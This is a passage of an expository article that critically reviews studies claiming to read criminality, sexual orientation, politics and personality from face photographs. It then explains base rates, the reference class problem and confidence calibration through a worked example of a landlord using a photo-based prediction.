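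Facial expression is one likely difference between the two groups of photographs. Wu and Zhang found that the criminals' upper lips were more curved on average, and that lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth met at a smaller angle. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a course case study, notes that smiling straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. People usually choose pictures for a company website to make a good impression, while the police have no such aim, so both measurements could differ even if the men's faces had the same structure. The sample photographs in the original paper fit this explanation, since the three criminals frown or scowl and the three other men smile faintly.

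In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang wrote that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked somewhat more relaxed. But a relaxed face is still an expression, not a facial structure. They conceded that they had not controlled for such faint differences. They also could not control for social class, and they expected their programs to do worse if somebody did. They called it "a serious oversight" to have taken court convictions at face value. If judges convict some men partly because of how they look, a program could learn to recognise men who are easily convicted, guilty or not.

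Hashemi and Hall's *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect* (2020) reported an even higher accuracy of 97% in distinguishing 5,000 mug shots from 5,000 other portraits. The mug shots, which are evidence only of an arrest, came from a NIST database, and the other portraits came from five research collections. According to Bowyer and colleagues, the mug shots were printed pictures digitised in grey with a single model of camera and saved in a file format that loses no detail, while the others were photographs of live people, taken with various cameras, saved in a format that does lose detail, and converted from colour to grey by Hashemi and Hall. Hashemi and Hall knew that the sources differed but thought that this might have contributed only slightly to the accuracy.

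Bowyer and colleagues tested how well a program could use such differences to label people as criminal or non-criminal. They trained a simple program on mug shots from the same NIST database and ordinary portraits from a single research collection, and it correctly labelled 95.86% of new pictures from these two sources. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, whose subjects should include almost no convicted criminals, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The program had learned to tell the first two collections apart, so its labels gave no information about people in pictures from other sources.

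Hashemi and Hall have since retracted their paper, saying they had not sought approval from their ethics committee, so they did not concede the confound by retracting it. But neither their experiment nor Wu and Zhang's supports the claim that criminals have recognisable faces, because in both, the pictures labelled criminal came from different sources than the pictures labelled non-criminal.

### Sexual orientation

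Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published the best-known of these studies in 2018. They used 35,326 pictures of white Americans from a dating website, where users state whether they are looking for men or women. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, their program could tell which was which 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. With five pictures of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges who saw single pictures scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

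These percentages are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a program gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 50%, often written as .50. An AUC of 81% does not mean the program would be right about 81% of the men it labelled gay, because that also depends on how common gay men are among the men it examines.

Wang and Kosinski thought that the program was mostly detecting the shape of the face. In their data, gay men tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians tended to have larger jaws than straight women. These differences are what the theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and facial features would predict. People cannot easily change the shape of their jaws, and the outline of the face was enough for an accuracy above 70% for men and 60% for women.

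Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, looked for a simpler explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance, habits and sexual orientation. Guessing which of two women was lesbian and which was straight, based only on whether each wore eyeshadow, was right 63% of the time. By the formula above, the shares of lesbian and straight women who wore eyeshadow differed by about 26 percentage points. Adding six questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and working outdoors, raised the accuracy to 70%. Guessing from height, a physical trait, was right only 51% of the time.

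The 70% is close to Wang and Kosinski's 71% for women, but the researchers gave no such figure for men, for whom the program had scored 81%. They did find differences between gay and straight men's habits that might have helped the program. Among men under 31, straight men were 75% more likely than gay men to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men grow less facial hair because of hormones, but in the survey gay men in their forties had as much as straight men, which suggests that the difference is due to fashion. Straight men were also more likely to work outdoors, which could explain why they looked darker in the dating pictures. The survey shows that habits differ enough to produce a high score, but it cannot show that the program relied on them, because the researchers did not have photographs of the same people.

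The apparent shape of a face depends on the camera angle. A low camera makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and a high camera does the reverse. If straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, they will appear to have heavier jaws. Wang and Kosinski replied that their network had learned to recognise people across different pictures and so focused on fixed features. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests of the same network by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand. White could use the network's descriptors to tell smiling from neutral faces 92% of the time and, in 576 test images, to pick out the faces turned to the right every time. This shows that the descriptors contained information about expression and pose.

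Leuner repeated the study for a master's thesis with 20,910 pictures from three other dating sites. The program scored 68% for men and 77% for women, where chance is 50%. Leuner then reduced each picture to a grid of five by five coloured squares, too coarse to show eyes, nose or jaw. A program trained on these grids still scored 63% for men and 72% for women, which is 13 of the full program's 18 percentage points above chance for men and 22 of its 27 for women. The squares may reflect skin to some extent, but they also reflect make-up, lighting and background.

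Leuner could not trace the result to any one confound. When Leuner balanced the groups so that gay and straight men were equally likely to have facial hair, or equally likely to wear glasses, the program still scored about 67%. The angle of the head was only weakly related to sexual orientation. But all the straight users came from one site, while most of the downloaded pictures of gay users came from two sites that catered only to gay men or gay women. Leuner mentions that websites may compress pictures differently and that a program could detect this. If the program did, the thesis has a milder form of the problem that undid the work on criminality.

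The two studies also differ in which facial features predicted sexual orientation. In the original, the outline of the face predicted it at least as well as any other feature, and the program did better with men. In Leuner's pictures, the outline was among the poorest predictors, and the program did better with women. If hormones had shaped the faces, one would expect the same features to stand out in both studies. But Leuner's users were younger, came from many countries and included some transgender women, so the comparison is not exact.

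*Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (Dawei Wang, 2022) gives more direct evidence about the photographs. Wang covered up dating pictures step by step until only a thin border of background was left, and a program could still predict orientation better than chance. It could also do so from three numbers, the brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. The predictions from the border alone could not have relied on the face, though these results do not show how much the border contributed when the face was visible.

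In an *Author Note* last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang list Leuner and Dawei Wang as successful replications. Both confirmed that software can predict sexual orientation from dating-site pictures, but neither established that it does so from facial structure. Kosinski and Wang defend their interpretation with maps of the image areas that influenced the program, which show that it used the face and ignored the background. They also report similar accuracy on Facebook pictures. They add that even if the program detected only grooming and lifestyle, the danger to gay people's privacy would remain. That is right for a government searching profile pictures, since the reason the method works would not matter to it, but it would matter to anyone who wants to use the method on other kinds of photograph, such as passport pictures or security camera footage.

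Human judges lose most of their advantage over chance when people do not choose their own pictures. In Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, Todorov describes an early study in which people could tell gay from straight men 58% of the time from pictures on dating sites, but only 52% of the time from pictures the men's friends had posted. In another study, people guessed correctly whether somebody was rich or poor 57% of the time from dating pictures, but only 51.5% of the time from photographs taken under standardised conditions. Kosinski and Wang, however, argue that their dating pictures cannot have been especially revealing, at least to humans, because judges did no better with them than judges in earlier studies had done with standardised photographs.

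The original figures are now also in doubt. In December 2024 the statistician Andrew Gelman published *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a blog post about a reanalysis that an anonymous psychologist had sent him. Wang and Kosinski had written that they removed some users at random to make the groups comparable. The reanalysts shuffled the shared data five million times and repeated the random removal each time. The published counts were lower than any they obtained. Their shuffles left between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, compared with the published 3,947, and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians, compared with the published 3,441. When they shuffled a later version of the data once and retrained the program, every AUC was below .57, compared with the published .81 and .71.

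Gelman, who had criticised this kind of research before, wrote that he had neither examined the raw data nor run the code. The reanalysts believed that somebody must have ordered the data by hand, but Gelman thought there might be an explanation nobody had considered. Wang and Kosinski had also altered the shared data to protect anonymity. They removed some variables, added a little random noise to the ages and face descriptors, and reordered the descriptors. They warned that results might be "minimally different" from the paper's, but Gelman found the gap larger than that. A little noise would hardly reduce .81 to .57, but if the reordering or the shuffling had separated the descriptors from the people they belonged to, any program would have scored close to chance.

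Kosinski and Wang's note is older than Gelman's post and deals with other objections. The reanalysis is a serious reason to doubt the published scores, but it is not a refutation until someone independent has checked it. Even if it is correct, it would not explain the results of Leuner and Dawei Wang, because they collected their own pictures.

### Political orientation

The most direct way to remove confounds is to photograph everyone the same way. In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) used photographs of 591 people recruited at a private American university, whose average age was 22. Participants took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and removed their make-up until a fresh wipe came away clean. They wore black T-shirts and held back their hair with pins and a headband. They sat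 upright at a fixed distance from the camera, breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person and cropped it to the face. These controls meant that the differences between dating sites, cameras or poses that were a problem in earlier studies could not have affected the results much.

The participants had answered five questions about how they vote and whether their views are liberal or conservative. Before testing the faces, the researchers removed the part of each score that they could predict from age, gender and ethnicity, so that a program couldn't do well just by recognising women, who were more liberal on average. They then predicted each person's remaining score with a formula fitted to everyone else. The predictions correlated .22 with the actual scores, barely higher than the .21 that human raters reached.

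A correlation of .22 means the program would pick the more conservative of two random people about 57% of the time, according to the arcsine formula, which assumes that both sets of scores are roughly normal. This is only an approximation because the participants leaned strongly liberal. Predictions from the face explained about 5% of the variation in political orientation. Age, gender and ethnicity predicted it about as well, with a correlation of .23, and the correlation rose to .31 when the program used them along with the face.

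The researchers also applied the formula to profile pictures of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. The correlation fell to about .13, which by the same approximation is a 54% chance of ranking two politicians correctly. The formula came from faces without make-up or styled hair, so it could not simply have learned how conservatives groom themselves. It still did slightly better than chance on such different people, which suggests that the association is not limited to one university. But the researchers warn that politicians are an unusual sample, because voters on the left and right may prefer candidates with different faces.

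The study cannot show why facial features are associated with political views. Kosinski and colleagues describe three possibilities. People might treat someone with a heavy jaw as dominant, and he might become more dominant as a result. Genes or childhood conditions might affect both face and opinions. People's opinions and habits might also change their faces, for example through diet, smoking or time in the sun. Conservatives in the study tended to have larger lower faces, which could reflect bone or body fat.

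The controls may also have left some differences between groups in place. Three assistants judged ethnicity from the pictures, and the analysis distinguished only "Caucasian" from everybody else. If people of Italian and Scandinavian descent at the university differed in both looks and politics, the program could have used their looks to predict their politics. Social class could have had a similar effect through weight or skin. The result is good evidence that a carefully standardised photograph contains a little information about politics, but much weaker evidence that a particular facial structure goes with conservative opinions.

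### Personality and careers

According to the business school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, finance professors Marius Guenzel and Shimon Kogan of Wharton and colleagues at Yale and Indiana University collected the LinkedIn pictures of more than 96,000 MBA graduates of leading American programmes. The graduates had chosen these pictures for employers to see. A neural network estimated each graduate's Big Five personality traits from the picture, and the researchers compared the estimates with the graduates' careers.

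The graduates took no personality test for the study. The network had learned from a different group of people, who had supplied photographs of themselves and filled in Big Five questionnaires, so its output for a graduate estimates how someone with such a picture would have answered. The researchers checked its accuracy on other large datasets. They call its estimates the "Photo Big 5", which distinguishes them from traits measured by a test.

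The estimates were related to pay, seniority, job changes and the rank of the graduate's business school. Higher estimated extraversion was the best predictor of salary and seniority. In some cases the predicted difference in pay between people with the most and least favourable estimates was larger than the difference between racial groups. The estimates were only weakly correlated with grades and business school admission test scores, so they added information that grades and test scores did not contain.

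The estimates could predict pay without measuring personality. If employers prefer people who look outgoing, those people will earn more whether or not they are outgoing. A successful manager may also be able to afford a better photographer, so the career may influence the picture. Todorov's objection to earlier studies, that people choose their pictures to impress a particular audience, applies here too. The pictures could still reveal something about personality, as Naumann and colleagues found with dress and pose in full-body photographs, but the information would then come from how the graduates presented themselves.

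Guenzel and Kogan say their study should not be taken as support for using face-based estimates in employment decisions, and they worry that employers could use them without applicants' knowledge. Guenzel adds that people might have less reason to work on their character if employers judged them by a face that does not show the improvement.

### Which claims have survived

The claims differ mainly in how well the researchers could separate the face from everything else in the picture.

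| Claim | Where the photographs came from | Reported result | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can recognise criminals | Police sources for one group, websites or research collections for the other | 89.5% and 97% correct | Collapsed, because the labels coincided with the sources |
| Facial structure reveals sexual orientation | Dating profiles | 81% for men and 71% for women, in pairs | Disputed, as are the figures; other researchers confirmed only that profile pictures are informative |
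| LinkedIn pictures reveal personality | Pictures chosen by the graduates | Estimates related to pay and seniority | Open, because employers' reactions or self-presentation could explain the link |
| Faces are associated with political orientation | Standardised photographs taken by researchers | r = .22 | A weak association that survived controls, in one sample of 591 people |

A better experiment could in principle support even the claim about criminals. Bowyer and colleagues expect such an experiment to fail, but they suggest comparing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record. Another option is to compare two similar faces from the same group photograph, such as a sports team's, where only one of the two people has a record. The camera, lighting and file format would then be the same for both. Bowyer and colleagues also mention a study in which human judges saw photographs,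 all from a single source, of convicted and unconvicted people. The judges did slightly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that something in the pictures other than the faces had probably influenced them.

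## From group statistics to one person

Suppose a program predicts from photographs which tenants will stop paying rent, and it scores 81%, the figure Wang and Kosinski reported for telling gay from straight men. This is generous, because faces reveal little about character and the reanalysis in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* has put even the original 81% in doubt. The program labels a landlord's applicant as someone who will stop paying. If one tenant in twenty stops paying, only about 13% of the people with that label will do so, so the label does not mean there is an 81% chance that she will.

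### What an accuracy figure counts

Such a program gives each photograph a score, and somebody chooses a threshold above which a person gets the label. Sensitivity is the share of people with the attribute who get the label. Specificity is the share of people without the attribute who do not get it. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Researchers can plot sensitivity against the share of people without the attribute who get the label (1 − specificity) at every threshold. The area under the resulting curve, or AUC, is the chance that the program scores a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it.

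Researchers calculate all of these figures by checking what the program does with people whose attribute they already know. The landlord knows what the program did and wants to know about the person. He or she needs the predictive value, which is the share of labelled people who really have the attribute. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* makes the same distinction for medical tests. Doctors and patients need predictive values, but most evaluations concentrate on sensitivity and specificity, partly because these should in theory stay the same however common the disease is. Predictive values change with the base rate, which is how common the attribute is in the person's population.

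Bayes' rule connects the figures. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate, then

predictive value = sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)].

The top of the fraction is the share of the population that has the attribute and gets the label. The bottom is that share plus the share that gets the label by mistake.

A test can also be easier than real use when researchers leave out the hard cases. A blog post, *Facial recognition technology and political orientation*, criticises a study that reported 72% accuracy in telling liberals from conservatives by their faces. More than half of the people in the study's dating-site sample described themselves as something else, such as green, libertarian or centrist, and were excluded. A program that can only answer "liberal" or "conservative" would be wrong about all of them. If such people made up half of a new group and the program labelled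 72% of the others correctly, it would be right about 36% of the whole group.

### A worked example

An AUC of 0.81 does not by itself determine sensitivity and specificity. Differently shaped curves can have the same area under them, as *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* illustrates with three examples. A common simplification is to assume that the scores of people with and without the attribute follow two bell curves of equal width. Let d be the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. For a random pair, the difference between the two scores then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

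AUC = Φ(d/√2), and therefore d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, provides tables for this conversion. An AUC of 0.81 gives d = 1.24. If the threshold is halfway between the averages, it is 0.62 standard deviations from each, and sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(0.62), or about 73%.

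If 5% of 10,000 applicants, or 500 people, will stop paying, the program correctly labels about 366 of them but also mislabels about 2,540 of the 9,500 who will pay. Only about 13% of the 2,906 people with the label will stop paying. An assistant that said "she will stop paying" of each person with the label would be wrong about seven times in eight.

| Base rate | Labelled, and will stop paying | Labelled, but will pay | Predictive value |
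|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 2,647 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 366 | 2,540 | 13% |
| 50% | 3,663 | 1,337 | 73% |

The program classifies 73% of the 10,000 people correctly in every row, and only the base rate changes. When few people have the attribute, the 27% of the others whom the program wrongly flags far outnumber the people it correctly flags. At a base rate of 5%, a landlord who assumed that everybody would pay would be right 95% of the time without looking at a photograph.

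The label is still evidence, because it multiplies the odds that someone will stop paying by s/(1 − c), which is about 2.7 here. At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 2.7 to 19. Someone with the label is about two and a half times as likely to stop paying as the average applicant, but will probably keep paying.

The predictive value matches the program's accuracy only in the last row, and researchers often test their programs on samples with a similar base rate. Wang and Kosinski, for example, made their groups of gay and straight people about equal in size. A reader who takes the accuracy from such a test as the chance of being right about a stranger unknowingly assumes a base rate of 50%.

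The figures in the table also depend on sensitivity and specificity staying the same across populations, which happens only if nothing but the attribute affects the score. This condition can fail badly with photographs. For example, Bowyer and colleagues' program labelled 63% of the portraits in a new collection criminal.

A stricter threshold makes the label more reliable but misses more people. For the label to be right half the time at a base rate of 5%, the program could label only about 85 of the 10,000 applicants. It would find about 42 of the 500 who will stop paying.

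Kosinski and Wang use a similar calculation to defend their work. They imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a program with an AUC of .91, their result for men with five pictures each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay, compared with seven in a random hundred. Of the top ten, nine would be gay. So even a program that is often wrong about the average person can be right about the few with extreme scores. But we can know this only if someone has tested the program's scores on a similar population, and it holds only if the program makes no judgment about almost everyone else. A general-purpose assistant that looks at one applicant's photograph usually has no tested score to use.

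### Which group the person belongs to

Bayes' rule requires a base rate, and the applicant belongs to many groups with different base rates. Suppose that 2% of women her age stop paying rent, but 10% of tenants in her city do. If the program works equally well in both groups, the predictive value of the label it gives her photograph is 5% when she is counted among women her age and 23% when she is counted among tenants in her city.

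This is the reference class problem, which goes back to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the main interpretations of probability all have their own versions of it, though many people think it affects only frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens. For example, even if 5% only expresses the assistant's degree of belief, one still has to ask which facts should determine that degree of belief, as *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) points out.

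Better statistics do not remove the problem either. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to Emily, a white woman of 20. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women of 20. The algorithm is calibrated for race and age, since 80% of those who score 8 have the outcome among both black and white people and in both age groups, but it is not calibrated for sex. Hu shows that no imperfect algorithm can be calibrated for every group, because one could always form a group of exactly the people it is wrong about.

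Doctors face the same difficulty with real patients. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, by the physician Ralph Stern (2010), reviews evidence that valid methods can assign very different risks to the same person when they use different risk factors. *On Individual Risk*, by the statistician Philip Dawid (2014), discusses the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can look up how many people died among those who share certain characteristics with Sam. Dawid calls this figure an "individualized risk" and asks whether it is also an individual risk, one that belongs to Sam himself. The difficulty is that the figure depends on which characteristics the insurer chooses.

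A photograph shows the applicant's approximate age, her clothes and perhaps the room behind her. Each of these suggests a group to compare her with, but the photograph does not settle which group to use. A more informative group would be based on whether she paid her last landlord, which the photograph does not show.

Viewers may also pick the wrong group from what they can see. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell an experience of the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. She may have judged by race, since most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so his clothes showed that he was not an attendant.

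### The narrowest group with good data

Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This would have helped at the Cosmos Club, where a black man out of uniform was certainly not an attendant. More specific groups also improve predictions on average. Suppose 10% of one half of a group of tenants and 50% of the other half stop paying. Predicting 30% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21, but using each half's own rate reduces it to 0.17. Thorn proves in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that preferring narrower groups gives the best possible accuracy if the relevant frequencies are known exactly. This holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning every measure on which forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

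In practice, the frequencies soon become unreliable because narrower groups have fewer members. In a group of 20 tenants, one more person who stops paying raises the nonpayment rate by five percentage points. Roth and Tolbert note that an insurer looking for customers identical in every way to a new customer would find none.

Groups can also overlap without either being narrower than the other. Roth and Tolbert quote a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99% if one treats him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. (With these numbers Alfred must have paid, because nine scouts and two Canadians make ten people only if he is counted in both groups. The puzzle works if eleven people paid.) Reichenbach held that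 no conclusion follows in such cases, but Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that one often does.

Philosophers still disagree about the rule. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, thinks it faces formidable problems, and Hu calls it at best "a partial heuristic". The rule is still sensible advice for a landlord with thousands of payment records, but it is much less useful to an assistant with a photograph. The narrowest group the assistant can identify might be women of about 35 with glasses and a blue coat, and probably nobody has counted how many of them pay their rent. If the assistant gives a figure anyway, it may be repeating a stereotype.

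Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions for large numbers of people. Suppose one model predicts that on average 10% of a group of 1,000 tenants will stop paying rent, and another predicts 30%. Whatever the tenants then do, at least one model will be off by ten percentage points or more. Its owners can correct it and compare the models again. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough to bring two fairly accurate models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people. But the procedure needs known outcomes, so it could work for rent payments but not for honesty, unless people first agreed on a criterion. Roth and Tolbert also accept that it does not solve the problem for a single person.

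In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability is the output of a method that selects some information about a case and turns it into a number. There is no true probability to compare that number with, and people should choose a method that is calibrated for the cases they care about. This is a plausible answer to the philosophical puzzle, but it gives the landlord no more reason to treat 13% as a fact about the applicant. Höltgen states that probabilities "are not properties of people" and depend on the chosen method and on data about others.

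### What insurers and doctors do differently

One could object that all knowledge of individuals rests on generalisations. A landlord who trusts a good reference assumes that people who paid before usually pay again. Insurers use group rates to set premiums, and doctors use them to recommend treatment. It seems unfair to let them reason this way but forbid an assistant from doing the same with a photograph.

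The objection is right that generalising is not wrong in itself. But an insurer who charges Alice according to a 1% death rate does not claim to know whether she will die this year. With 10,000 customers like her, the insurer expects about 100 deaths, and if that estimate is right, it does not matter to the business which customers die. In Höltgen's account, calibrated predictions serve this purpose because they show how many events will occur, but not which ones. A landlord with one flat and one applicant has no large group over which errors can cancel out.

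When doctors advise a patient, they can give the rate for similar patients instead of a definite prediction. The actress Angelina Jolie reported that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a figure that presumably came from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to regard it as her own risk, as long as one remembers that another method might have produced a different number. Because her doctors gave her an estimate rather than telling her that she would get cancer, she could ask where the number came from and decide how to weigh the 13% chance that she would not.

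An assistant could follow their example if it had a tested program and a suitable base rate. It could tell the landlord that about 13% of applicants with this label stop paying, and which applicants the figure comes from. If it wrote "she will stop paying" instead, the landlord would not know the rate or which group it came from. Philosophers dispute whether even a very high rate would justify a flat claim about one person, but at a rate of 13%, she is far more likely to keep paying.

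## Matching stated confidence to accuracy

When an assistant tells a landlord that an applicant has a 13% chance of missing her rent, no one can tell from her case alone whether the figure was right. If the assistant gives the same figure for a hundred applicants, about 13 will miss their rent if the figure is right. If 40 do, the assistant has misled the landlords who relied on it. Testing stated confidence therefore takes many judgments and a record of how each turned out, and that record is usually missing for judgments of character from a photograph.

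### Calibration and resolution

A judge is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the claims he makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. Researchers often measure how far a judge falls short of this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the judgments into bins by stated confidence, for example 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of judgments that were right:

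ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of judgments in bin m and N is the total. An ECE of 0.20 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

A well-calibrated model's confidence can still be uninformative. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its users cannot tell which answers to trust. It lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently.

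The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score splits into parts if one groups together all judgments with the same stated confidence. Let group k contain nₖ judgments made with confidence pₖ, of which a share aₖ were right, and let a be the share that were right overall. Then

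B = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge. The sum after the minus sign is resolution, which grows as the groups differ more in their shares of right answers. The term a(1 − a) depends only on how often the judge is right and is largest, at 0.25, when the judge is right half the time.

### Confidence in judging extraversion

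The online workers who judged pairs of faces for Jaeger and colleagues picked the more extraverted person 51.1% of the time. Suppose an assistant does equally well and states the same confidence p for every pair. All its judgments then fall into one group, so its resolution is zero and its score is

B = (p − 0.511)² + 0.511 × 0.489.

| The assistant always says | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
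| 51% | 0.001 | 0.250 |
| 63%, the workers' average guess at their own accuracy | 0.119 | 0.264 |
| 90% | 0.389 | 0.401 |

The assistant that says 51% is almost perfectly calibrated, but it would hardly help an employer choose the more outgoing of two applicants. Over a hundred pairs, the employer would make about one more correct choice than by tossing a coin, and coin tosses given 50% confidence would also score 0.250. In information theory, a certain answer to a question with two equally likely answers provides one bit, while an answer that is right 51.1% of the time provides about 0.00035 bits. The employer would need nearly 2,900 such answers to get as much information as from one certain answer.

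Another assistant might recognise the more extraverted person with certainty in 2.2% of pairs and guess in the rest. It would also be right 51.1% of the time, since 0.022 + 0.978 × 0.5 = 0.511. If it stated 100% confidence when it was certain and 50% when it was guessing, it would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.2445. The score improves only slightly because the certain pairs are rare, but for those pairs the employer would have an answer worth acting on. The workers' bets showed no sign of this ability.

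A model with some resolution can reduce its error rate by withholding the answers it is least sure of, but it may have to withhold many right answers too. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of factual questions wrong. Its confidence had an AUC of 0.71, which here means that a random right answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one 71% of the time. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, about the highest reported for such questions in the studies they reviewed, it would still have had to withhold about 28%. With an AUC of 0.5, withholding answers would not reduce the error rate.

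### Judgments that supply no outcomes

None of these measures can score a judgment of honesty without a criterion for honesty. Developers could calibrate a model to something else, but no substitute fully measures honesty.

One option is to calibrate the model on questions with known answers and hope that its confidence is equally reliable elsewhere. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this with text questions in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia. For each training question, they sampled several answers and noted how often the most common one came up. They then worked out how often answers with that level of consistency were correct, and trained the models to state that accuracy as their confidence.

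GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by an average of 0.57 on new questions from the same three fields, but by only 0.03 on three sets of questions from other fields. It improved from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones, but worsened from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is discouraging, though it comes from a single test, because judging character from a face is probably more like repeating a misconception than answering a legal question. Models that had learned to rate their confidence in one answer also did not become reliably better at saying which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, but its ECE on TruthfulQA was still 0.13.

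Other researchers have found better transfer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned calibration only from mathematics. Its stated confidence was then much better calibrated on obscure factual questions, although it got few of them right. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that transfer works best between tasks that require similar kinds of thinking. In all three studies, however, the new questions had answers, so the researchers could check how well the calibration had transferred, which nobody could do for a judgment with no criterion.

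Even in people, confidence may indicate accuracy for one kind of picture but not for another. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 laypeople whether photographs of damaged goods, receipts and similar evidence were real or made by AI. Their accuracy rose from about 30% when they rated their confidence at 2 out of 7 to 82% when they rated it at 7. Jaeger and colleagues found no such relation when people judged personality from faces. The two studies had different participants, but a researcher who had tested only the evidence photographs might have concluded that people's confidence tracks their accuracy whenever they judge pictures.

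Developers could also calibrate a model to what people report about themselves. These reports come close to the truth about feelings, beliefs and identity, but they are less trustworthy about personality. The extraversion questionnaire in Jaeger and colleagues' second experiment had an internal reliability of .87, so people answered its questions consistently, but they could still have been wrong about themselves.

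Suppose a model calls people outgoing with 70% confidence, and 70% of them do describe themselves that way. Suppose also that 80% of those who call themselves outgoing really are, as are 20% of those who do not, and that looks make no difference to these shares. The share of people whom the model describes correctly is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The model would pass a calibration test at 70% confidence while being right 62% of the time, because the test would check its answers against the same self-reports it learned from. If people with a certain look exaggerate their good qualities more than others do, the model would learn those exaggerations too.

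Finally, a developer could show each portrait to a hundred people, record how many find the person trustworthy, and train a model to predict that number. Since a crowd's average impression is stable, the model might achieve good calibration and good resolution. It could then accurately report that about 80% of viewers would find the tenant trustworthy. But if it reported 80% confidence that she is trustworthy, it would be using a figure about viewers to make a claim about her.

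The results for extraversion show how much these two claims can differ. For each pair of faces, Jaeger and colleagues compared the share of viewers who chose a person as the more extraverted with whether that person actually was. The correlation was .06, too small to distinguish from chance. In a blog post, *How accurate are your first impressions?*, they advise people to get a second opinion on impressions from a face, but this works only if it comes from somebody who knows the person.

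Yona and colleagues propose a different aim, which doesn't require knowing whether a model's answers are correct. They call it faithful uncertainty, and it means that a model's words should match its internal state, so that "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer if asked again. A faithful model would not sound sure about an answer that changes from one attempt to the next, but they accept that it would still make confident errors.

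Steyvers and colleagues' experiment indicates how large those errors can be. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its consistency directly, without first checking how often consistent answers were correct, its ECE was 0.27 higher because the model was more consistent than accurate. Developers couldn't do that check for a judgment with no known answers.

### What models' stated confidence depends on

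Several studies from 2026 used questions with known answers to test whether models are less confident when their reasoning is poor or the picture shows little.

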